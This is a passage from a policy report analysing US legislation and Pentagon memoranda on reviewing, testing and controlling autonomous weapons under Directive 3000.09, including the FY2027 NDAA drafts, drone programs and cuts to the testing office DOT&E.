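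Parts of the bill would need redrafting. Its certification rules apply to excepted weapons, which include semi-autonomous ones, so they seem to cover ordinary guided missiles, even though nobody was trying to ban them. The bill also lets the Pentagon develop an excepted weapon only if the Secretary certifies that it has already completed operational testing. Taken literally, this condition is impossible to meet, because the Pentagon has to develop a weapon before testing it.

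#### The HALO Act

Schiff's bill stays closest to the directive's structure, keeping two reviews and the same three approving officials at each stage. But it replaces "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a requirement that a designated commander exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objected when the Pentagon deleted several references to control in 2023, and the bill's wording would restore the idea.

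The bill would also settle some of the directive's ambiguities. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from review only if it were incapable of working autonomously, so a drone with a working search-and-strike mode would need review even if its manual forbade crews to use it. A supervised gun defending a base would need review if its field of fire included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure.

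Another clause would bar uncrewed weapons that lose communications from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but Schiff would apply it to autonomous ones as well. The truck-hunting drone could then hunt only while its radio link worked, which would remove much of its military value against an enemy who jams radio signals.

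### How do the two NDAA texts compare?

The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June, and the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed language. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds practical conditions that would make it easier to tell when a weapon fell short of that standard. According to the Arms Control Association, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The weapon must also have fail-safes that allow manual control, give its operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets.

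The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. This requirement is weaker than the Senate's because an officer can be responsible for an attack without having exercised much judgment over it.

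| | Human judgment | Testing | Senior review | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Appropriate levels, with consistent monitoring of AI-enabled weapons | DOT&E must ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions | Two approvals by one under secretary | None for the senior review; officials may postpone an updated legal review |
| Gillibrand | Appropriate levels, plus a ban on most autonomous weapons | The Secretary must certify realistic testing | One senior official approves; Congress must also approve weapons outside the exceptions | None; emergencies allow later notice |
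| Senate committee text | Appropriate levels, with supervision and fail-safes | DOT&E oversees realistic testing; a repository records failures and near misses | Puts the existing process into law | Not directly addressed |
| House text | Preserves command responsibility | Apparently left to the Pentagon's update | Apparently left to the Pentagon's update | Apparently left to the Pentagon's update |

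The Senate committee did not address waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether the existing waiver would remain in force. A directive cannot override a statute, so if the law required the review without an exception for urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary would probably lose the power to waive it. Congress should either state that it intends this result or write a waiver into the law.

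The House committee's text is broader than the Senate's in that it explicitly covers software for planning operations, developing targets and choosing munitions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a conventional plan passes through many specialists who check each other's work. AI may weigh the same factors, he said, but it is nearly impossible to see how it reached its answer.

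### Should the requirements be in law?

The main argument for a statute is that the Pentagon would have to persuade Congress before removing the review, instead of telling the committees afterwards. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to use the FY2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

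One argument against legal restrictions is that technology may change faster than the law. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for planning and targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he also expected that restrictions would be hard to loosen in time as the technology improved. For example, a rule requiring constant supervision of a drone might make sense while drones are unreliable, but later prevent troops from using a better one.

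Basumallik and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this problem. Congress could put all or part of the directive into law while letting the Pentagon waive or depart from some of it, or it could make detailed rules expire after one or two years so that lawmakers had to reconsider them. A short expiry period is risky because the safeguards would lapse if Congress failed to agree on a replacement.

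The objection about speed applies much more to technical detail than to the review itself, which dates from 2012 and has remained in place through large changes in AI. The Coons-Reed bill would put into law specialized terms such as "state transition matrix", which describes how a system moves from one operating state to another. A better statute would leave such language to the directive and allow waivers of the review that have a fixed time limit and require prompt notice to Congress.

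### Where does the FY2027 NDAA stand?

The FY2027 act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed the bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, 216 to 212. Most Democrats voted against it to protest the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason, as Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). These votes are therefore weak evidence of either party's views on the rules for autonomous weapons.

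The House further complicated the defense bill's passage by arranging to attach the unrelated SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes to pass the act, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until it reached him.

The latest clear evidence of the bill's status is from 15 October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the version the House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the committee and floor stages but no compromise text. The Senate bill is S. 4784 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

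According to *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026), by mid-November Republicans had only a few weeks to pass their priorities before a Democratic majority took over. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

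## Have faster drone and counter-drone programs put pressure on the review?

The Pentagon has sped up its drone and counter-drone programs without formally changing the senior review. Hegseth's main memoranda on drones and AI, from July 2025, January 2026 and June 2026, do not mention Directive 3000.09. They put pressure on the review indirectly, by moving authority over drones to new officials, shortening other approvals and, in one case, letting a board waive rules not required by law.

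The push for speed began before the current administration. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the rewritten directive that January, promoted Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

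| Measure | Mentions the directive? | Changes who approves weapons? | Shortens approvals? | Allows waivers of department rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone memorandum, July 2025 | No | Colonels and Navy captains may buy and test small drones | 30 days for requests to arm small drones | No, but the services must change or delete conflicting rules of their own |
| Counter-drone task force, August 2025 | Not among its listed references | The task force's director can buy weapons | No deadline reported | None reported |
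| AI strategy memorandum, January 2026 | No | No | No deadline for weapons, but new AI models must be in use within 30 days of release | Yes, if no statute sets the requirement |
| Manager for unmanned systems, June 2026 | No | The manager decides when most drone programs advance | No set deadline | No |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Not reported | Not yet, but the Pentagon wants buying powers for it | No deadline reported | None reported |
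| Counter-drone guidance, September and November 2026 | Not in the department's summary | No | About 10 days for legal reviews | No, but it encourages interim approvals |

### The 2025 drone memorandum

On 10 July 2025, Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy, test and train with small drones (up to 55 pounds). His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), set a goal of giving every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. It required the boards that handle requests to arm small drones to respond within 30 days. It also let the first general or admiral in the chain of command approve large purchases of American models after testing.

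None of these approvals replaces the senior review. The directive's approvals are "supplementary" to the requirements in other Department of Defense policies. A drone that finds and attacks trucks on its own would therefore need approval from a weapons board as well as from the under secretaries and the vice chairman.

The memorandum cancels two earlier policies by name, both about buying or operating drones. It also orders the armed services to change or delete their internal policies that overregulate small drones. This order does not apply to the directive, which is a department-wide policy. Hegseth's statement that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hinder lethality could describe the directive, but it is a weak basis for ignoring it because the memorandum names the policies it cancels.

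The memorandum is fairly cautious about autonomy. It lets colonels test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the tests take place in controlled environments. This gives colonels less freedom than the directive alone would, because the directive does not require senior approval for tests and experiments.

Software changes put greater pressure on the review. Hegseth wants front-line troops to be able to modify drones within 24 hours, using interchangeable payloads and software packages. Units would log data daily so that developers could retrain AI models overnight. Updates would reach the drones within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and quick authorization from a commander.

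Suppose a unit owns a drone that homes only on trucks its operator has marked, and a new software package lets the drone search for trucks by itself. The cybersecurity check would cover insecure code, not a change in who selects the target. The updated drone would need senior approval, but someone would have to notice that the update had made it autonomous. The commander is best placed to notice this, but the memorandum calls for the commander to decide quickly.

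The memorandum also calls for the department to rate contracting officers and program executives by "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness". An official who pauses a purchase to ask whether a drone needs senior review would not earn a better rating for doing so and might receive a lower one.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

*Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as the Pentagon's effort to mass-produce cheap drones. The group matters to the review mainly because of its budget. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested about $54 billion for the group, about 240 times the roughly $226 million it had previously received, according to Inside Government Contracts. All the drone and counter-drone lines in the request totaled nearly $74 billion.

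Senior officials approve a weapon system once at each stage, even if the department buys ten thousand identical drones, so more money does not automatically mean more senior reviews. The number of reviews depends more on the number of different designs, and the 2025 memorandum encourages variety. It calls for buying drones in small lots, to meet broad requirements that the department updates every few months, so that no supplier becomes entrenched.

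An office that bought four different truck-hunting drones in a year could therefore need four approvals before fielding them, all from the same three officials. If companies had already finished developing the drones for sale, there might be no formal development stage for the department to approve, which would leave the fielding decision as the only senior check. The reviewers would have to work faster or examine each weapon less closely, unless the department gave them more staff.

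### Can the Barrier Removal Board waive the senior review?

The most direct threat to the review comes from the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. It orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements" and escalate obstacles for immediate resolution.

The obstacles Hegseth lists in the memorandum include limits on data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He told officials to approach questions of risk as if the country were at war. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", a phrase the memorandum does not define.

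The board's power, read literally, covers the senior review. No statute requires the review, and requiring three senior officials to approve a weapon before troops can use it slows fielding. Hegseth signed the memorandum as Secretary, while a Deputy Secretary, who ranks below him, approved the directive. An official who wanted the board to waive a review could reasonably argue that it may.

The arguments that the board lacks the authority to waive the review are stronger. The directive already lets the Deputy Secretary waive it, but only for urgent military need. Lawyers usually prefer a specific rule to a general one, and that limit would mean little if the board could waive the review for any AI weapon. The board is also under an official who gives only one of the three approvals needed before development and none before fielding. A waiver from the board would let him set aside decisions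 that the directive gives to the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman.

The power to escalate is easier to reconcile with the directive. In a speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the team could take obstacles to the Deputy Secretary. The directive lets the under secretary for research and engineering ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, so the board could raise a weapon's delay with the Deputy Secretary without bypassing the directive.

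The choice of route also affects what Congress learns. The 2025 law that requires notice within 30 days applies to waivers under the directive or its successor. If the board granted a waiver by itself, the department might argue that the waiver fell under the January memorandum and that it owed the committees no notice. If the department then deployed a lethal autonomous weapon, it would still have to include it in the yearly report on such weapons, but that could be many months later.

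Neither the memorandum nor Hegseth's account of the team names a weapon for which the board has waived senior review, though the memorandum also has a classified annex on special initiatives. The board may have dealt only with software permits and contracting rules, the kinds of obstacle Hegseth described in most detail.

Other parts of the strategy could conflict with the directive even if the board doesn't change the review. Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. If one of those models selected targets for a weapon, replacing it every few months would change the weapon's algorithms, and a substantial change requires new approvals. Thirty days would also leave little time to test each new version against an enemy who adapts.

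One of the strategy's seven projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Both can experiment without senior approval. The directive constrains them when a successful experiment moves toward formal development or operational use. The strategy required each project's intended users to carry out an initial demonstration within six months.

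The strategy also directs the chief digital and AI officer to align existing AI guidance with it. This order might partly cover Directive 3000.09, which contains rules on AI. But the under secretary for policy is responsible for the directive, so the AI officer could recommend changes but does not appear to have the power to rewrite it.

### The manager for unmanned systems

On 29 June 2026, Hegseth put nearly all the Pentagon's drone programs under one official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. The manager reports to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and outranks everyone except Feinberg and Hegseth on buying unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers aerial drones weighing up to 1,319 pounds, robotic boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons, and software for autonomy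 and swarming.

The largest existing programs stay outside the manager's control. Scanlon notes that these include the Air Force's uncrewed combat jets, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and two large Navy drones, the MQ-25 Stingray and MQ-4C Triton. The manager therefore mostly oversees the smaller, cheaper weapons that the department wants in large numbers.

This changes who approves weapons, but not who conducts the senior review. The manager is now the "milestone decision authority" for these programs, the official who decides whether a weapon moves to the next stage of development. That decision is part of the ordinary purchasing process, so a truck-hunting drone that the manager considered ready for full development would still need the senior review.

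In practice, the officials who conduct the review may find it harder to reject a weapon. The memorandum directs the under secretary for acquisition, who must approve a weapon before fielding, to help the manager use purchasing powers to deliver drones quickly. It also orders the heads of all parts of the department to give the manager expedited help, stating that "speed of execution is paramount." The under secretary can still reject an unsafe weapon, but doing so takes more independence when the same official has been told to support the program.

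The memorandum also creates an executive board, chaired by Feinberg, to guide the manager. Its named members include the vice chairman and the under secretaries for acquisition and for research and engineering, so most of the officials in the senior review will already have discussed these programs as their backers. The under secretary for policy is not a named member, although Feinberg can add others. The policy office could therefore review new weapons more independently than the other reviewers, but it could also be the last to hear about them.

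Hegseth also gave the manager a say in the rules. The under secretary for policy remains in charge of policy but must coordinate everything related to unmanned systems with the manager. The manager must coordinate with the under secretary on any revision of "governing UxS [unmanned systems] and autonomy policy". The memorandum came 24 days after President Trump ordered the update of the directive, so the official responsible for fielding drones quickly should have a say in the update. Coordination normally lets an official object to a change but not block it.

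Some of the manager's powers could help the review. The manager can stop any system in the portfolio from reaching the field, to the extent the law allows, and will set safety certification standards. One office is also now responsible for both the drones and the software that commands them. CSIS wanted the directive to cover such software, and a single office could more easily submit a drone and its software for review as one weapon.

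The department said it created the new portfolio manager to speed up development, buying and fielding at scale. Its announcement, reproduced in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), did not mention human judgment or the review of autonomous weapons. A sentence on the directive would have made clear to program offices that the new manager's approval was not enough, though a press release need not list every rule that still applies.

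### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a full command under a four-star officer. In April he had told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing combatant command. According to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026), the new command will focus on advancing autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services.

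The team building the command is called Project Agincourt. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth, and their one-page memo of 30 November set these dates, according to Vincent:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's buying powers and "service-like authorities"
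- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work

Vincent's account of the memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the senior review, and the command cannot yet approve weapons. Creating a full combatant command requires legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Hegseth could use this power to give the command some control over buying drones, but Vincent reports no proposal in the memo to delegate the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review.

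"Service-like authorities" would probably let the new command develop and buy its own equipment, as US Special Operations Command does. The directive already covers every combatant command, so a weapon would not be exempt from the senior review because the new command developed it. But the directive assigns the detailed duties of design, testing and monitoring to the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities. Autonomous Warfare Command did not exist in 2023 and is not on that list. If it gains authority to develop weapons, the updated directive should add it, or program offices could disagree about who must perform those duties.

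### The counter-drone task force

In August 2025, Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a separate organization for shooting drones down. His stated reason, quoted in TWZ's *New Pentagon Task Force Aims To Accelerate Drone Defense*, was that the Pentagon "must focus on speed over process". The task force replaced an earlier joint office and reported to the Deputy Secretary. Its director can buy weapons and fund new efforts of up to $50 million each, according to Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025). After 36 months, the department is to review whether to keep the task force.

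The order that founded the task force required that Directive 3800.01E, which assigned responsibility for countering small drones, be revised within 60 days. The order's references do not include Directive 3000.09. Because Hegseth's Pentagon openly ordered changes to one directive, it is less likely that he meant the task force to override the senior review without saying so.

In June 2026, the task force came under the new manager for unmanned systems and became responsible for countering robotic boats and ground vehicles as well as aerial drones. Many of the weapons it buys probably do not need the senior review, because the directive exempts jammers and many supervised defenses. The review matters more for interceptors that choose their own targets and that nobody can stop after launch.

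Hegseth also gave base commanders in the United States more freedom to use counter-drone weapons. On 8 December 2025, he replaced about ten older memoranda with a single policy, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The policy covers when a commander may act against a drone, not whether the military may field the weapon, so an unsupervised interceptor still needs senior approval.

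### What did the autumn 2026 guidance change?

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026, which the department released on 2 October, deals more directly with the approval of counter-drone weapons. It changes four kinds of approval, according to a department summary in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).

| Approval | What it decides | Change |
|---|---|---|
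| Authority to operate | Whether a system meets cybersecurity rules | A single process for the whole department, due within 30 days, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for tested systems |
| Radio spectrum | Which frequencies a system may use | The chief information officer must review the process and recommend ways to speed it up |
| Weapons safety | Whether a weapon is safe to handle and use | No repeat review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk |
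| Legal review | Whether a weapon complies with the law | Generally 10 days once lawyers have the necessary information, with completed reviews shared across the department |

The senior review is not among them. The guidance could still affect it through the legal review, which must be complete before the senior officials approve a weapon for fielding. Ten days may be enough to review a new mount on a familiar gun, but it is very little time to review an interceptor whose software picks targets in ways that its developers cannot fully explain. The limit is somewhat flexible, because the ten days start only when the lawyers have what they need, and they can ask for more test data.

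The guidance also requires all officials who can approve counter-drone weapons to treat delay as an operational risk, rely on earlier approvals and test data for comparable systems, and use interim or conditional approvals if testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office.

These rules could cover the senior review, since the under secretaries and the vice chairman are approval authorities in the ordinary sense. But if an official does not respond within 30 days, the silence does not count as approval, and the Secretary's office only learns of the delay. An interim approval from someone else would not be enough either, because the directive requires the senior approvals before troops use even a prototype in operations. An earlier senior approval could cover a second interceptor only if that interceptor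 fell within its scope.

An interceptor with retrained software might similarly look like the same system in the same configuration under the safety rule, since nothing on the outside has changed. But under the directive, the need for a second senior review depends on whether the algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. A weapon could therefore avoid a second safety review and still need a second senior review.

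The task force will also collect technical data, shared hazard assessments and approved ways of reducing risk for all safety reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). If the senior review's staff can use this shared record, it could improve their review by letting them see how similar weapons had failed elsewhere.

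#### The corrected copy

Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" dated 5 November. Vincent reports that, according to a footnote, the correction removes references to the deputy general counsel for programs under the department's portfolio managers. Components must now send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser.

The new copy also drops a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the deputy general counsel's help. The line did not define the review and may have meant an ordinary legal or purchasing check. Either way, the directive requires the senior review, and deleting a line from a memorandum on counter-drone weapons does not repeal that requirement.

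The corrected copy may affect the independence of legal reviews more than it affects the list of approvals. Legal reviews now pass through an adviser inside the organization that is trying to field the weapons. The general counsel's office still receives them, and the directive separately gives the general counsel a role in the legal part of the senior review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

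### Was the review ever the main delay?

There is good evidence that the senior review causes little delay. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. In his memoranda, Hegseth complains about radio frequencies, cybersecurity permits, safety boards and battery certification, but not about the review. Most drones whose operators pick the targets are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

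This evidence is weaker than it looks for the weapons that matter most. Breaking Defense noted that the 2019 statement could mean either that no proposed weapon met the conditions for review or that those that did received waivers. If weapons received waivers, the review did not hold them back, but it also provided little protection. Gregory Allen's description of the review as a "formidable barrier" suggests that developers may have avoided proposing weapons that would need it. Any resulting delay would not appear in records of completed reviews.

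The history also comes from a period when the department was buying far fewer autonomous drones. If the Pentagon spends tens of billions of dollars on them, more designs will need approval, and a review process that caused no delays in 2019 could become a bottleneck.

The opposing argument, that speed and new chains of authority weaken the review, depends mostly on incentives. Feinberg supervises the manager for unmanned systems, chairs the board that guides the manager's programs, and decides whether a weapon may skip the senior review. Someone with all three jobs will hear often about the harm caused by delays. Hicks also promoted Replicator while she held the same waiver power, but Feinberg's responsibility for drones is wider and more formal.

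The autumn guidance also requires officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The department's summary does not mention a matching record for the risk of approving a weapon too soon. Careful officials can still refuse, and writing down their reasons may strengthen a good refusal, but an official who is unsure will find it easier to approve than to refuse.

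The new chains of authority have made the review easier to weaken, but so far no memorandum has removed it, and no public account shows that officials skipped it for a particular weapon to save time. The waiver for urgent cases would be the easiest way to do so. It remains an exception only while most cases are not urgent, and Hegseth has told the department to treat delay itself as a military risk. If the Deputy Secretary applied that view to every drone program, nearly any weapon could qualify for a waiver.

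If the review was never the main delay, deleting it in the update that Trump ordered would get very few drones to troops sooner. The Pentagon could save more time by giving the reviewers enough staff and setting a deadline for their decisions, as it has done for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. The deadline could be longer for weapons that choose their own targets.

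## Are the testing requirements still being carried out?

The directive's testing rules have not changed since January 2025, but the Pentagon now has far fewer people to check that the armed services follow them. In May 2025, Hegseth cut DOT&E, the department's independent testing office, from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. The office had 45 by January 2026. Public sources do not show whether any autonomous weapon has reached troops without the required tests.

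### Who tests the weapons, and who checks the tests?

The armed services do most of the testing. They must do it whether or not DOT&E oversees the weapon, so a staff shortage at that office does not excuse them from testing a drone.

Under the directive, DOT&E must oversee standards for realistic operational tests and set standards for the data that programs collect after fielding. It also judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met the testing standards. It approves the operational test plans of the largest purchasing programs and other programs designated for its oversight. For all other weapons, the service that wants the weapon also plans the tests and interprets the results.

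The most detailed instructions are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, a manual that DOT&E issued in December 2024, partly under the directive's authority. It requires the services' test agencies to withhold a set of test data from developers. Some of that data must differ from anything in the training data, since a model can do well on familiar images and fail on new ones. For a drone that targets trucks, the withheld set might include trucks under camouflage nets and buses that resemble trucks from above. The agencies must also try to deceive the model and test whether operators can recognize and react to unexpected behavior.

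The manual does not cover generative AI, the kind behind models such as Claude, or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. DOT&E planned to add both once testing procedures for them had matured. The directive's general rules still apply to a weapon that uses either technique, but the manual gives test agencies no procedure for testing it. Hegseth's order to put new AI models into use within 30 days of their release makes this gap more serious.

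The manual lets DOT&E approve exceptions to its procedures for programs on DOT&E's oversight list. The manual's list of responsibilities does not name anyone to approve exceptions for other programs, which could leave each service to decide how closely to follow the manual.

### The 2025 cut to DOT&E

Hegseth ordered the cut on 27 May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies it by citing an internal review that found redundant and nonessential functions slowing the delivery of weapons. The memorandum limited the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, most of the office's 2025 budget, which CBS News put at roughly $377 million.

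Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 staff, including 82 civilians, while CBS News reported 118 civilians. The figure of 126 is the number of authorized positions reported by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Vacant posts probably explain much of the difference. On any of these counts, the office lost more than 60 percent of its civilian staff or positions.

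The memorandum also directed DOT&E to eliminate any "non-statutory" functions immediately. Read literally, that order could cover some of the office's duties under Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy, not law. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons programs, but it does not require DOT&E to write standards for small autonomous drones. The directive still assigns those duties to the office, and there is no public sign that the office has formally dropped them.

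The cut quickly drew objections. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Reed warned that a skeleton staff might be unable to oversee critical programs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that the order would also remove 100 to 200 contract staff. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes a former Trump official who doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires of DOT&E.

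The Pentagon has reversed part of the cut. The table shows the authorized civilian positions in each unit, as reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The May 2025 column adds up to only 89, perhaps because it leaves out units that the reorganization abolished.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
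| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |

Most of the new positions went to the space and cyber units, which together regained 10 of the 16 they had lost. The air, naval and land units, which presumably oversee most drones, robotic boats and ground vehicles, regained only 5 of 34. The reorganization also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which, judging by its name, was the part of DOT&E most concerned with autonomous weapons.

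### What has the office stopped checking?

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. For the three years before that, the total had stayed between 237 and 266. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counts 99 removals in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, which would fit GAO's totals if DOT&E also added seven programs.

GAO found that some of the removed programs had finished testing and that the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, so not every removal is a loss of oversight. In some cases, however, DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office objected in an earlier letter that DOT&E no longer oversees operational testing of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the service's highest priorities. Neither that aircraft nor the Army's new rifle, which POGO gives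 as another example, is an autonomous weapon, so the shorter list is better evidence of DOT&E's general capacity than of how it treats weapons under the directive.

Oversight of faster purchasing programs is more relevant to drones. The "middle tier" route lets the services develop and field weapons without some of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more programs on this route, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programs. The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

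The directive formally closes that loophole by applying its testing rules to every purchasing route. But if a service fast-tracked a truck-hunting drone and tested it poorly, DOT&E might never examine the results. The senior officials who approve the drone for fielding must verify that it has been tested under realistic conditions, but the directive does not require them to have a DOT&E report, so they could end up relying on assurances from the service that wants the drone.

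GAO also found a lack of expertise. Action officers had taken on more programs, often in fields they did not know well, and they reported gaps in electronic warfare in particular. Realistic tests of drones have to include jamming, and an official with no background in it may not notice that a test used an unrealistically weak jammer.

The directive also leaves it to DOT&E to order tests of new operating states after a system is fielded. If the office has nobody to follow a drone's software updates, it may never order those tests. The services must still test changes on their own initiative, but no outside office would decide whether they had done enough.

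GAO based these findings on staffing records, documents and interviews between January and June 2026. The action officers' warnings deserve some caution, since their office has lost most of its staff and they have an interest in arguing for more. But the staffing and program figures do not depend on their opinions. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a fielded weapon with an undetected defect. A less capable testing office would find fewer defects, so the lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring.

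DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive, stating in its introduction that the office "continued its mission to ensure adequate testing". The fiscal year ended four months after the cut, so the report covers little of the period in which the smaller office had to manage alone. Congress had asked DOT&E for a separate account of how the reorganization affected testing, which was overdue in May 2026. By June, the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

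### Do AI projects follow the responsible-AI guidelines?

A second Pentagon office with testing duties under the directive is short of staff. The chief digital and AI officer must issue guidance on testing AI in weapons and define what programs must do to follow the department's responsible-AI policies. By February 2026, the division that runs the responsible-AI program had filled three of its 10 authorized positions. The department's main council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

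These figures come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report examined how the department carries out its responsible-AI guidance. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the four largest armed services and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one AI project. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that its 10 cases could not represent them all.

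The 10 projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), by Chiara Eisner, describes them as a mix of weapons and other tools. In a photo caption, Eisner identifies three weapon-related projects for target recognition and seeing through camouflage. It is unclear whether any of them selects its own targets and so counts as autonomous under the directive.

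GAO asked about six "tenets" from a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The answers were mixed:

- Four officials said that the requirements for their project did not align with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring.
- Six had identified risks in using their project in operations, and four had not.

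The last result is hard to interpret because a team that found risks may have tested its system more carefully than a team that found none.

Officials told GAO that they fell short partly because they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Some projects were also at an early stage, so their teams may still adopt the missing safeguards.

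Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo and were not binding rules. This is true of AI projects in general, but Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 implementation plan for responsible AI, which develops the same six tenets. Senior reviewers must check this before they approve a weapon. Weapons programs therefore have less freedom to ignore the tenets than Czyz's description suggests.

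The Air Force's complaint suggests that company secrecy could already make the directive's audit requirement hard to meet. The uncertainty about monitoring also matters, because a program should not pass the senior review before fielding if its managers still do not know whether anyone will monitor the weapon.

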